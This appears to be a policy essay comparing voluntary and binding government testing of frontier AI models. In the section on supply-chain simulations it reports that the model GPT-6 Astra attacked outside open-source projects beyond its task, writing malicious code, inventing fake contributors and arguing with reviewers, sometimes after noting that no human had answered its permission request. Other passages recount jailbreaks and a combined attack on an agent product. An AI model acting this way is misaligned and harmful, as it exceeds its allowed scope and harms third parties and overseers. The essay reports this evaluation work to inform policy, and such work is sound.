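Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists some reasons for caution. UK AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. A well-run company would be harder to attack. In its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the fastest successful run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Many real networks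 have nobody watching them at night, and $50 is a small fraction of what a human expert would charge for the same work.

Repeated testing also helps governments estimate when a dangerous ability will become freely available. In July 2026, UK AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. So when testers find a new hacking ability in a closed model, defenders may have about half a year before anyone can download a model with the same ability and remove its safeguards.

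In a joint preliminary assessment that month, CAISI, the American centre, and its British counterpart found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

### Reporting the results

Testers normally report to the company first. For a jailbreak, the most useful report is a full record of the successful attack, which engineers can replay and use to build a fix. The testers may not be able to check the fix. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

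CAISI works with other US government agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which can use the findings to advise defenders. The public usually sees a shorter version of the findings, because details of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Sometimes the testers publish their own report, as the British and American institutes did after jointly testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In other cases the company summarises the findings in its system card.

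The company then decides whether to release the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI published the system card on launch day, 3 September 2026, and included a worrying result from UK AISI.

### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated supply-chain attacks

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target is likely to install. Open-source projects are attractive to attackers because strangers can submit code to them. UK AISI wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra would attack such projects when asked only to complete a cybersecurity test. AI agents had already attacked real third parties during several cybersecurity tests, including one of UK AISI's own.

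AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests run with Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate everything that the tested model interacts with. When Astra typed a command or submitted code to a project, another model made up the response, so Astra could not harm anyone. The testers turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, which might otherwise have blocked an attack before they could observe it.

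They also made the scenarios tempting. The challenge was difficult, previous attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In the main version, the instructions did not mention whether the model could use it.

Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did, though UK AISI gave GPT-5.5 a smaller set of tests. Astra typically chose an outside project, wrote malicious code for it and invented people to submit the code for review. Sometimes it first built trust with harmless contributions, or used other fake accounts to post supportive comments. In some runs it argued against security reviewers who had correctly spotted the problem.

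OpenAI's system card gives a lower rate from UK AISI's testing, 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), when the instructions did not mention internet access. The two figures evidently come from different counts, and UK AISI may have changed the scenarios or what it counted as an attack between them. Either change would be reasonable while developing a new test, but would mean that the 29.2 per cent rate depends on the test's design as well as on the model.

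When the testers explicitly ruled out internet access, the system card's count fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. In a separate check, they took the 10 scenarios most likely to lead to an attack and told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on a gap in the instructions. This is only partly reassuring, because people often give vague instructions, and Astra sometimes attacked even when the instructions were clear.

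The model also seems to have understood that it might not be allowed to do everything it was considering. In the runs most likely to produce an attack, it always considered the scope of the task in its chain of thought. It asked for permission 81 per cent of the time. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 27 per cent of cases it went ahead anyway, sometimes after noting that no human had written the message. Requiring an agent to ask before doing something risky would not have been enough here.

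The comparison between Astra and Sol is probably more informative than either percentage alone. UK AISI chose difficult scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the result doesn't imply that Astra would attack strangers in 29 per cent of its ordinary work. Astra might also have completed fewer attacks with its classifiers on. But if both models faced similar scenarios, the difference between Sol's 6.3 per cent and Astra's 29.2 per cent needs an explanation.

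Astra may be more willing to break the rules. It is also a much better hacker, and the percentages count completed attacks, so some of the increase could come from greater skill. Astra may also have recognised more often that it was in a simulation and treated the attack as harmless. UK AISI said it did not yet know how much this had affected the results, and began further experiments to find out.

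OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the company's launch announcement said that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time" and Astra did so 0 per cent of the time. Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may stay within a boundary in one setting and cross it in another. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

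A buyer who read only the launch announcement would have concluded that Astra was the safer model on this point. The system card gave UK AISI's attack rates for Astra but not for earlier models. The comparison with Sol came out on 28 September, 25 days after the launch.

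## The case for voluntary agreements

UK AISI could run its supply-chain tests on GPT-6 Astra only because OpenAI chose to give it access. Supporters of voluntary agreements think governments can learn a great deal this way, and that making tests compulsory would slow them down and make companies less open. These supporters include the Trump administration, CAISI, the companies that signed, and analysts who prefer that the industry regulate itself.

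### A lasting arrangement or a first step

Some of these supporters think voluntary agreements are the best permanent way to govern frontier AI. Others think they are the best way to start, and that binding rules should follow once the tests are good enough.

The administration is closer to the first view. In the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump attributed America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was also considering whether to turn the September accord into laws or regulations, so its position may not be settled.

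In *Taking Standards Seriously*, a law journal article, Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue for self-governance through voluntary standards that companies and other interested parties work out together in an open process, as happened with earlier digital technologies. They call this approach "second-best" because they believe practical constraints put ideal governance out of reach. Their argument only partly fits the current agreements. CAISI negotiates with companies individually, and the administration has not published its August framework, so neither arrangement came from an open process.

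Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is somewhere between the two camps. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he describes the September accord as a path towards self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step". But in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he accepts that a federal law could help consumers and industry, provided it is a single statute that overrides state laws. In November, he argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that there was a chance for light-touch legislation, since anything heavier would have to survive a presidential veto.

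Cato's support for voluntary testing also has limits. Londoño's *Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won’t Reassure Anyone* (Cato Institute, 2026) objects that outsiders would not know what officials were testing for under the August framework or what they had found. Secret results will not reassure people that a model is safe, if that is the purpose of the testing.

Several of the companies' leaders treat the agreements as a first step. Zuckerberg called the September accord "a start". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body to develop tests for frontier models. Once the tests were shown to work, models "would be required to pass" them before deployment in the United States, according to his proposal as quoted by SiliconANGLE. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,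 all wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the voluntary commitments and CAISI's testing among the "building blocks" of a federal system. The leaders of three of the five companies whose models CAISI tests have therefore asked for something stronger than the agreements they signed.

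### Speed and flexibility

On the day in July 2023 when the White House announced AI companies' voluntary commitments, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation said that governments and companies could create and refine such commitments much faster than laws (ITIF, *Starting With Private Sector Commitments*, 2023).

The record since then mostly supports them. The June 2026 order gave officials 60 days to design a framework with developers, and they had one in August. In December several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles for responsible AI development. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that negotiations had begun only two months earlier, after King Charles invited the parties to a meeting in Scotland.

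Congress has been much slower. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters in September that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report by the House's AI task force, and that consensus was "elusive". The task force had only written a report, but a statute based on it would have been harder to replace, which makes this a strong example for supporters of voluntary agreements.

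This speed is partly due to how little some agreements require. It is easier to agree on ten general principles than on a date for handing over a model, and the Dumfries House text is not a testing agreement. CAISI's agreements are better evidence because they give government staff access to models.

Voluntary agreements are easier to change than laws. When the commerce secretary gave CAISI new priorities, it could renegotiate its 2024 agreements without a vote in Congress. Tests also need frequent revision, and a law that named The Last Ones as its standard test would have been out of date as soon as a model completed that test.

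A legislature can avoid this problem by writing only the duty into law and leaving the tests to an agency. A statute might require companies to submit their most capable models and let CAISI choose the tests and change them as often as it liked. Flexibility is therefore a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but a weaker reason to have no statute. Governments can also reach voluntary agreements faster than they can pass laws, but this is a better reason to use agreements while drafting a law than to rely on them permanently.

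### Learning what to measure

When NIST announced the May agreements, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI". A binding rule usually needs a threshold, and officials cannot enforce one fairly if the measurement depends on how they set up the test.

The two attack rates from UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, 29.2 and 12 per cent, show that a stable measurement is still far off. If a law had banned the release of any model that attacked outsiders in more than 20 per cent of runs, Astra would have failed by the first rate and passed by the second, and OpenAI would have had good grounds to sue.

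Testing many models is the way to get better measurements, and CAISI and UK AISI have been able to do this under voluntary agreements. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which is evidence that companies will hand over models without being legally required to, and that a government team has had substantial practice testing them.

Hassabis makes a similar case for learning first in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He writes that AI is advancing faster than our understanding of it and that even experts disagree about what will happen, so testing has to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". In the plan that SiliconANGLE describes, early testing would supply the evidence for a formal protocol that the government could later make compulsory. Some of the institutions for this are already appearing. Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists,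 notes that the June order created the first federal review framework for frontier models, and considers it an important shift even though it is voluntary.

The need to learn how to test models mainly supports voluntary agreements as a first step, because the argument weakens as the tests improve. It could support a permanent arrangement if models kept changing so fast that no test stayed reliable for long. But it is hard to tell when the learning is finished. Some test will always need more work, so a company that simply dislikes regulation can keep saying it is too early for rules.

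### Secret knowledge

AI companies can't assess some risks alone. For example, much of the relevant information about nuclear weapons is too sensitive for a private company to have, so Anthropic asked the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, to help assess its models for nuclear risks.

The two then went beyond testing and worked with the US national laboratories to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests. The company now runs it on conversations with Claude. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A classifier like this may let a company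 benefit from government expertise without its staff having to learn the secrets behind it.

All of this supports government involvement in testing, whether voluntary or required by law. Government scientists would know just as much about weapons if companies had to submit their models. But secrecy causes more trouble for binding rules, which supporters of a permanent voluntary system could reasonably count in their favour. A company that receives confidential advice can act on it or ask for another meeting. If an official blocks its product because of a classified test, the company will want to know exactly what it failed, and the official may not be free to explain.

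### Foreign competition

Competition with China has shaped American policy. Trump refused to sign an AI order on 21 May 2026 over concerns that it could make the United States lose ground to China, according to an Associated Press report cited in THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026). The version he signed twelve days later was voluntary and cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The 30 days come before a model's planned release to "other trusted partners", who get it before the public does, so the wait before a general launch could be longer than 30 days.

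A 90-day review could take up much of the lead over foreign developers. UK AISI found in July that recent open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If foreign developers were a similar distance behind, a 90-day review would take up roughly two-fifths to three-quarters of the lead, and a 30-day review would take up a seventh to a quarter.

This probably overstates the harm. While a model waits for review, the company can continue its research and use the model internally, so its technical lead need not shrink. It would lose sales, and perhaps some customers who didn't want to wait, but that would hurt it less than losing its lead. Much also depends on whether a rule applies to everyone. Hassabis's proposed requirement would cover any frontier model deployed in the American market, so a Chinese developer would face the same tests there. American companies would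 be at a disadvantage only in other countries, and only if they held back a model everywhere until it had passed at home.

Londoño worries more broadly that officials will regulate before they know what they might be giving up. Rigid rules "could smother a fast-moving technology before its benefits are fully understood", Londoño wrote in the *Washington Examiner*. Both arguments are weak against a law that requires testing without delaying a launch, but much stronger against a licence that takes months to obtain, as long as foreign rivals face no similar delay.

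### Candour and the flaws found in 2025

One argument for voluntary agreements is that companies are more candid with a government that cannot punish them. An engineer who expects a tester to help fix a weakness has a good reason to point it out. If the tester can also fine the company, the company's lawyers will probably want to check every document first, and the company will withhold some.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that their work with the two institutes was voluntary, though neither has made the argument in quite those terms. Both gave the testers things that most companies would guard closely. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without the usual refusals and internal policies on biological misuse. UK AISI could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening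 our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes handing over models with every level of protection, including none, along with documents about known weaknesses. The testers could also see the scores that Anthropic's classifiers gave each attempt, so they knew when they were close to succeeding. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies supplied private tools and details of their safeguards.

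In September 2025, NIST announced in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that the testers' findings had led both companies to make "concrete security improvements". NIST left it to the companies to give details.

CAISI's best-known find was in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. The team found two new security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker because other defences would block them. It then combined them with an attack on the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The case also supports the argument from learning, because a rule that required separate tests of the software and the AI might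 have missed an attack that exploited both.

UK AISI worked on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse from May 2025, through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met roughly weekly, and UK AISI's findings led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By OpenAI's account, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. By then, anyone trying to develop a universal jailbreak would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account. At Anthropic, government testers found a universal jailbreak so serious that the company restructured its safeguards instead of only patching the vulnerability.

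This is good evidence that voluntary testing can make products safer. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), even groups that also wanted binding standards granted that companies had "made progress on voluntary agreements". But the companies chose which successes to describe, and they described them after making the fixes. In the ChatGPT Agent case, early access helped CAISI understand the system, but the version it attacked was one OpenAI had already released, so the problems weren't caught before release.

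### Whether the gains depended on voluntary access

Many of these gains probably did not depend on the agreements being voluntary. CAISI's team would have been just as good at combining attacks if a law had required the company to provide the product. A law can also require a company to hand over a model without its safeguards, describe those safeguards, and repair serious flaws.

Helpfulness is hard to require by law. A company under a legal duty could provide only what the statute listed, on the last permitted day, and give the testers no further help. Under voluntary agreements, OpenAI built special test versions in response to UK AISI's results, and Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the testers during critical phases. Both companies concluded that sustained work like this revealed more than one-off evaluations did.

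Still, people can be candid under binding rules, as American aviation shows. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft, but it generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a separate programme run by NASA. Amodei has suggested federal supervision of aviation as a model for AI, according to SiliconANGLE. A similar division of roles could let engineers speak freely to testers while a different office enforced the rules.

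A company that is open with testers by choice can also stop being open. In September 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI's pre-release testing, a year after praising the institute's work on its safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI could still examine the model later, but it could no longer influence the safeguards before launch. With a legal right to access, the institute might have had less help from Anthropic's engineers, but it could have tested the model before release.

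Cooperation was also easy in the 2025 cases. OpenAI had as much reason as CAISI to want the flaws in ChatGPT Agent fixed, since an attack would have hurt its own customers. The repair took a day, and neither company's account describes a finding that forced it to postpone a major launch. A voluntary agreement would face a much harder test if officials found a danger that would take months to fix while a competitor was about to release a similar model.

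## The case that only binding rules will work

Advocates of binding rules think a voluntary agreement would fail in that situation, because sooner or later a company would release its model anyway.

After the September accord, Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said the only way to reduce AI's harms to Americans was through legal liability, regulation and "fundamentally changing the race dynamics" among developers, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, has said that "voluntary commitments will not cut it". The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) takes the milder position that self-regulation under the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

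Not all advocates of binding rules object to voluntary testing itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances*, welcomed the June order's benchmarks and early government access, then asked Congress to make them mandatory. The disagreement is mostly about what happens when a company does not want to cooperate.

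### Refusing, delaying and withdrawing

A company can avoid a voluntary test without breaking any law. It can decline to sign, hand over the model a few days before launch, or let an agreement lapse. ARI and 19 other organisations wrote in their September letter to Senate leaders that the companies' commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

Companies' freedom to leave a voluntary agreement can weaken testing even if none of them leave. A testing institute with no legal powers needs companies to invite it back, so it has a reason to accept a late copy of a model or to word a finding gently. UK AISI's blunt report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that it has resisted this pressure so far, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if an institute had given in.

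Governments can also abandon voluntary agreements. The Lexington Institute's *Beware of Today's Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation* predicts good results from a voluntary framework, but warns that a later executive order could revoke it and perhaps impose unreasonable restrictions instead. The next administration revoked Biden's order on AI. A company that wants to know the rules five years ahead therefore has its own reason to prefer a statute.

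A company that breaks a public pledge may face legal consequences. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, by Furchtgott-Roth and Arner, cites a Washington Post report in which an unnamed official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, said that departures from the 2023 White House commitments might count as deceptive practices. Such a case would be hard to win, because the commitments were broadly worded and set no specific deadlines. A company that announced its withdrawal before changing its conduct would not be deceiving anyone.

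### A game between two companies

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that even companies that care about safety use these freedoms because of a collective action problem, in which each company acts sensibly for itself and all of them end up worse off. A company that launches late may lose customers and the investors who pay for the computing its next model needs. Thomas quotes Anthropic, which dropped a guarantee about new releases and said it made little sense to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

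A game with invented numbers shows how this works. Companies A and B each have a new model and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to wait for testing or rush to release. The numbers stand for everything a company gains, including profit and reputation.

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gains 10, B gains 10 | A gains 4, B gains 14 |
| **A rushes** | A gains 14, B gains 4 | A gains 6, B gains 6 |

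If B waits, A gains 10 by waiting and 14 by rushing. If B rushes, A gains 4 by waiting and 6 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and gain 6 each, although each would have gained 10 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies may prefer that everyone tests, but a promise with no penalty for breaking it doesn't change the payoffs in the table.

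A binding rule changes the payoffs by adding an expected penalty for rushing, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Without a penalty, rushing gains a company 4 more than waiting if its rival waits and 2 more if its rival rushes, so an expected penalty above 4 makes waiting the better choice in both cases. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine has to be above 8. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to be above 40.

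A penalty that is too small may stop only one of two rival companies from rushing. Suppose the expected penalty is 3. If its rival waits, a company gets 11 by rushing and 10 by waiting. If its rival rushes, it gets 3 by rushing and 4 by waiting. Each company does better by doing the opposite of the other, so the likely result is that one rushes and the other waits. A weak law could therefore leave the more careful company as badly off as it was under a voluntary agreement.

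If the penalty is high enough, both companies wait, neither is fined, and each gains 10 instead of 6. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow on its own. Thomas would create the penalty through an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Every frontier developer would have to join, and the body could fine a member or suspend its model.

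The game only describes cases where a company expects to profit from rushing, which isn't always true. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the September accord. A developer may gain more by delaying a model that seems likely to cause a scandal, whatever its rivals are doing.

### When the companies play again

In the game, the companies also choose only once. In practice they release models every few months, so a company that rushes one release will face the same rivals at the next. This repetition is the best theoretical reply to the argument for penalties.

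Suppose each company waits as long as the other has always waited, but a single breach ends the cooperation for good. A company that rushes gains an extra 4 now. In every later period it gets 6 instead of 10, a loss of 4 each time. Let δ be the value a company puts today on a gain of 1 in the next period. Waiting is at least as good as rushing when

10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ / (1 − δ)

The left side is the value of gaining 10 in every period, and the right side is the value of gaining 14 once and 6 in every later period. The condition simplifies to δ ≥ ½. When δ = ½, the future losses are worth 4 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 4, which cancels out the gain from rushing.

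So if each company values next period's gain at least half as much as this period's, both can keep waiting without any law. That requirement is easy to meet when a period lasts a few months, since few companies would value money next quarter at less than half of what it is worth today. But the result depends on conditions that hold only partly in AI.

**Rivals have to see a breach.** The companies that signed the September accord are not well placed to enforce it on one another, although Trump said, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A competitor can see a launch but can't easily find out whether the testers had three weeks or three days, or whether the company ignored their findings. If a breach stays hidden for one extra period, the company collects the extra 4 twice before its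 rival reacts, and the minimum δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. If the company can rush for four periods before anyone notices, the minimum rises to 0.84.

Regulators, like competitors, have trouble detecting breaches, and they can't fine a company for a violation they don't detect. Koonin lists verification among the hard constraints on any system of AI governance. But a law can give inspectors the right to see a company's records, a right its competitors don't have.

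**There have to be few players.** AI meets this condition fairly well. Thomas expects an American industry body to have perhaps a dozen members, compared with the more than 3,000 firms under FINRA. But a dozen is still many more than two, and in a group, ending cooperation also punishes the companies that kept their word. It could hurt the public more, because every company would stop waiting for tests. The table leaves out that harm, since it counts only what the companies gain. Companies that tried to organise something better among themselves might break competition law, a problem Thomas thinks a statute would have to solve.

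The game has to go on for a long time. If both companies know which round is the last, neither has a reason to wait in that round, so neither has a reason to wait in the one before, and so on back to the first. Uncertainty about the future also weakens cooperation. A company might value next period's money at 0.9 of today's but see only an even chance that the competition will continue on similar terms. Its effective discount factor, δ, is then 0.45, so it rushes.

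Some people talk about AI as a race that somebody will win for good. On the day of the accord, Trump said the race with China would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". An executive who saw competition between companies the same way would have the most reason to rush when the decisive model was close, and that model might also be the most dangerous one.

A single valuable release could have a similar effect. If rushing one model were worth 30 instead of 14, the company would need a δ of at least 0.83 to wait. Repetition can therefore explain why companies keep promises when they would gain little by breaking them, but it gives much less reason to expect restraint when the gain is unusually large.

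### Companies that never sign

Voluntary agreements also tend to attract the companies that find them easiest to keep. A company that does little testing would have to change the most if it joined, and if it stays out, it can take customers from companies that wait to test their models before release. The Lexington Institute predicts that other developers will eventually "skirt" the voluntary framework.

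xAI is a partial counterexample. In April 2026 Thomas described it as the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum. It agreed to CAISI testing the following month and signed the accord in September, so a government can sometimes bring in a company that has stayed out of the industry's own body. But that depends on the government's influence over each company, and a company it has not persuaded has no obligation to take part.

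A law can cover every company in its jurisdiction if it defines them well. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) advises selecting developers, not individual models, for review. The abilities of today's systems depend on the underlying model, computing power and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A list of models could miss a dangerous product built by adding better scaffolding to an old model. Thomas would decide who has to join based on a company's computing power, revenue and research spending. An American law would still have little power over a foreign developer that posted its model's parameters online.

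### Bad results and existing law

UK AISI could not have stopped OpenAI from launching GPT-6 Astra, even if it had thought the simulated supply-chain attacks were a good reason to wait. Advocates of binding rules think companies should not make such decisions alone when the effects on outsiders are so large.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replies that existing law will punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates answer that those laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Thomas adds that the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst disasters, because the company responsible would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm. Insurance offers only limited help. Thomas notes that private insurers offer American nuclear plants policies of only $500 million, while a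 single airliner may be insured for $750 million to $2 billion.

The US government has other ways to act before a disaster. In June 2026, concerns about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's latest models led to export controls, as BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* recounts. So a worrying discovery can have serious consequences under a voluntary system, at least when officials can find a legal power that applies.

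But officials had to improvise. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that government and industry had not agreed how severe a jailbreak must be to count as a warning sign. A source told Axios that the export controls might have been avoided with a standard way to judge this. Anthropic might well have preferred a published rule.

The same episode supports the objection that tests are still too immature to serve as legal thresholds. Thomas has a sensible answer. Under the proposed industry body, a high score on a test of biological risk would oblige the company to run a specified set of further tests, and only poor results on those would lead to more safeguards or a block on release. A mistaken first result would then delay the release rather than block it. The body could also make minor changes to its tests immediately, though the supervising agency could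 reverse them. This answers the objection reasonably well for rules about testing, but a decision to block a release would still need a measurement good enough to defend in court.

### Auditors and captured regulators

Companies that signed the September accord choose their own auditors. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that this kind of arrangement lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders. In its letter, ARI asks for mandatory, independent audits.

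Williams and Scurrell (2026) explain in *The Watchtower Imperative* that independence matters because an organisation that wants to launch a product tends to design its evaluation to confirm that the product is ready, rather than to find as many failures as possible. They point out that aviation and finance do not rely on companies' own assessments. The comparison with finance is not straightforward, because listed companies generally choose and pay their auditors too. The important difference is probably that the law requires those audits and a regulator can punish a bad auditor. Under the accord, an auditor may worry most about being replaced by a more lenient one the following year.

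Binding rules have a similar weakness because an industry can gain control of its regulator, a problem known as regulatory capture. AI companies would be unusually well placed to try this because they have most of the expertise and a great deal of money. Under Thomas's plan, they would also help write the rules and hold seats on the body's board.

Thomas accepts that the danger is real but thinks it already exists, since companies shape policy through lobbying that few people see. The plan would add independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and a federal agency with the final say. There is some precedent in finance, where the SEC required more varied governing boards, with seats reserved for the public, after a scandal among share dealers in 1994.

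Thomas is less convincing on whether established companies would use the rules to keep out newcomers. Frontier models already cost billions, so the extra cost of compliance may not matter much, as Thomas argues. But a delay might matter a lot if a newcomer needed approval from a body on which all its competitors sat.

Politicians can also capture a regulator. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, supports independent standards and auditing but opposes a regulator under White House control. A president could use such a regulator to reward friendly companies or punish critical ones. The risk of capture is a good reason to design a regulator carefully, but it is a weak argument for voluntary agreements, because they let companies get their way without capturing anyone.

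### Whether pledges displace laws

Some advocates of binding rules also worry that a pledge makes a law less likely. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published a week before the accord, three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage, The News International reports. Politicians facing an election could point to the accord as a response. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations said the White House meeting seemed to show that the government was listening but had not given up its view that regulation holds back innovation. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), Liu fears "a decade of voluntary commitments" that ends without enforceable accountability.

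The events of September are weak evidence for this. On the day of the signing, Senator Ted Cruz blocked an AI safety bill that Senator Mark Warner had tried to pass by unanimous consent, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. But a single objection is enough to defeat a bill under that procedure. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, had reported before the signing that wider negotiations were already stuck. The accord therefore did not cause the stall, though it may have made it more comfortable to leave the talks stalled.

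Voluntary steps can also encourage legislators to go further. Senator Josh Hawley responded to the June order by calling for his own bill to make reporting and monitoring mandatory, according to the law firm King & Spalding. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to independent evaluators in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation applauded the commitment and urged the government to make it enforceable.

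Binding rules face more basic obstacles than the accord. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that industry self-regulation is more likely to fill the gap because Congress is slow and divided and recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies. Thomas is more hopeful and sees a possible bargain in which the industry gets a federal law that overrides state laws and safety advocates get rules with real penalties. In mid-September, Stan (2026) described a Senate draft with roughly those terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But two days later, ARI and the other groups told the Senate that states must stay free to set stricter rules, so some of the strongest supporters of binding rules had rejected the industry's half of the bargain.

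## The "move fast and break things" critique of AI companies

Many people who want binding rules also think AI companies have kept the habits of consumer web companies while building something much more dangerous. They often sum up this complaint with an old Facebook motto, "move fast and break things".

### What the motto meant

Mark Zuckerberg explained the motto "move fast and break things" in a February 2012 letter to investors, filed with Facebook's application to sell shares to the public. He wrote that most companies slow down as they grow because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities. The motto meant that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough."

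"Move fast and break things" was Facebook's advice to its software engineers. If one of them broke a page on the site, colleagues could restore the old version, and users lost little. Even so, Zuckerberg replaced the motto with "move fast with stable infrastructure" at a developers' conference in April 2014, explaining that fixing bugs had been slowing the company down.

Critics kept using the original phrase, "move fast and break things." Jonathan Taplin used it as the title of a 2017 book about the damage that Facebook, Google and Amazon had done to culture and democracy. By then, it usually described companies that leave other people to deal with their mistakes.

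### The charge against AI companies

Critics say AI companies release models first and fix them later, even though some of the possible harms can't be fixed and many would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, or make a criminal forget how to grow a pathogen. Unlike a ChatGPT user, a hospital whose network is attacked by an AI agent may never have chosen to deal with the company that built the agent.

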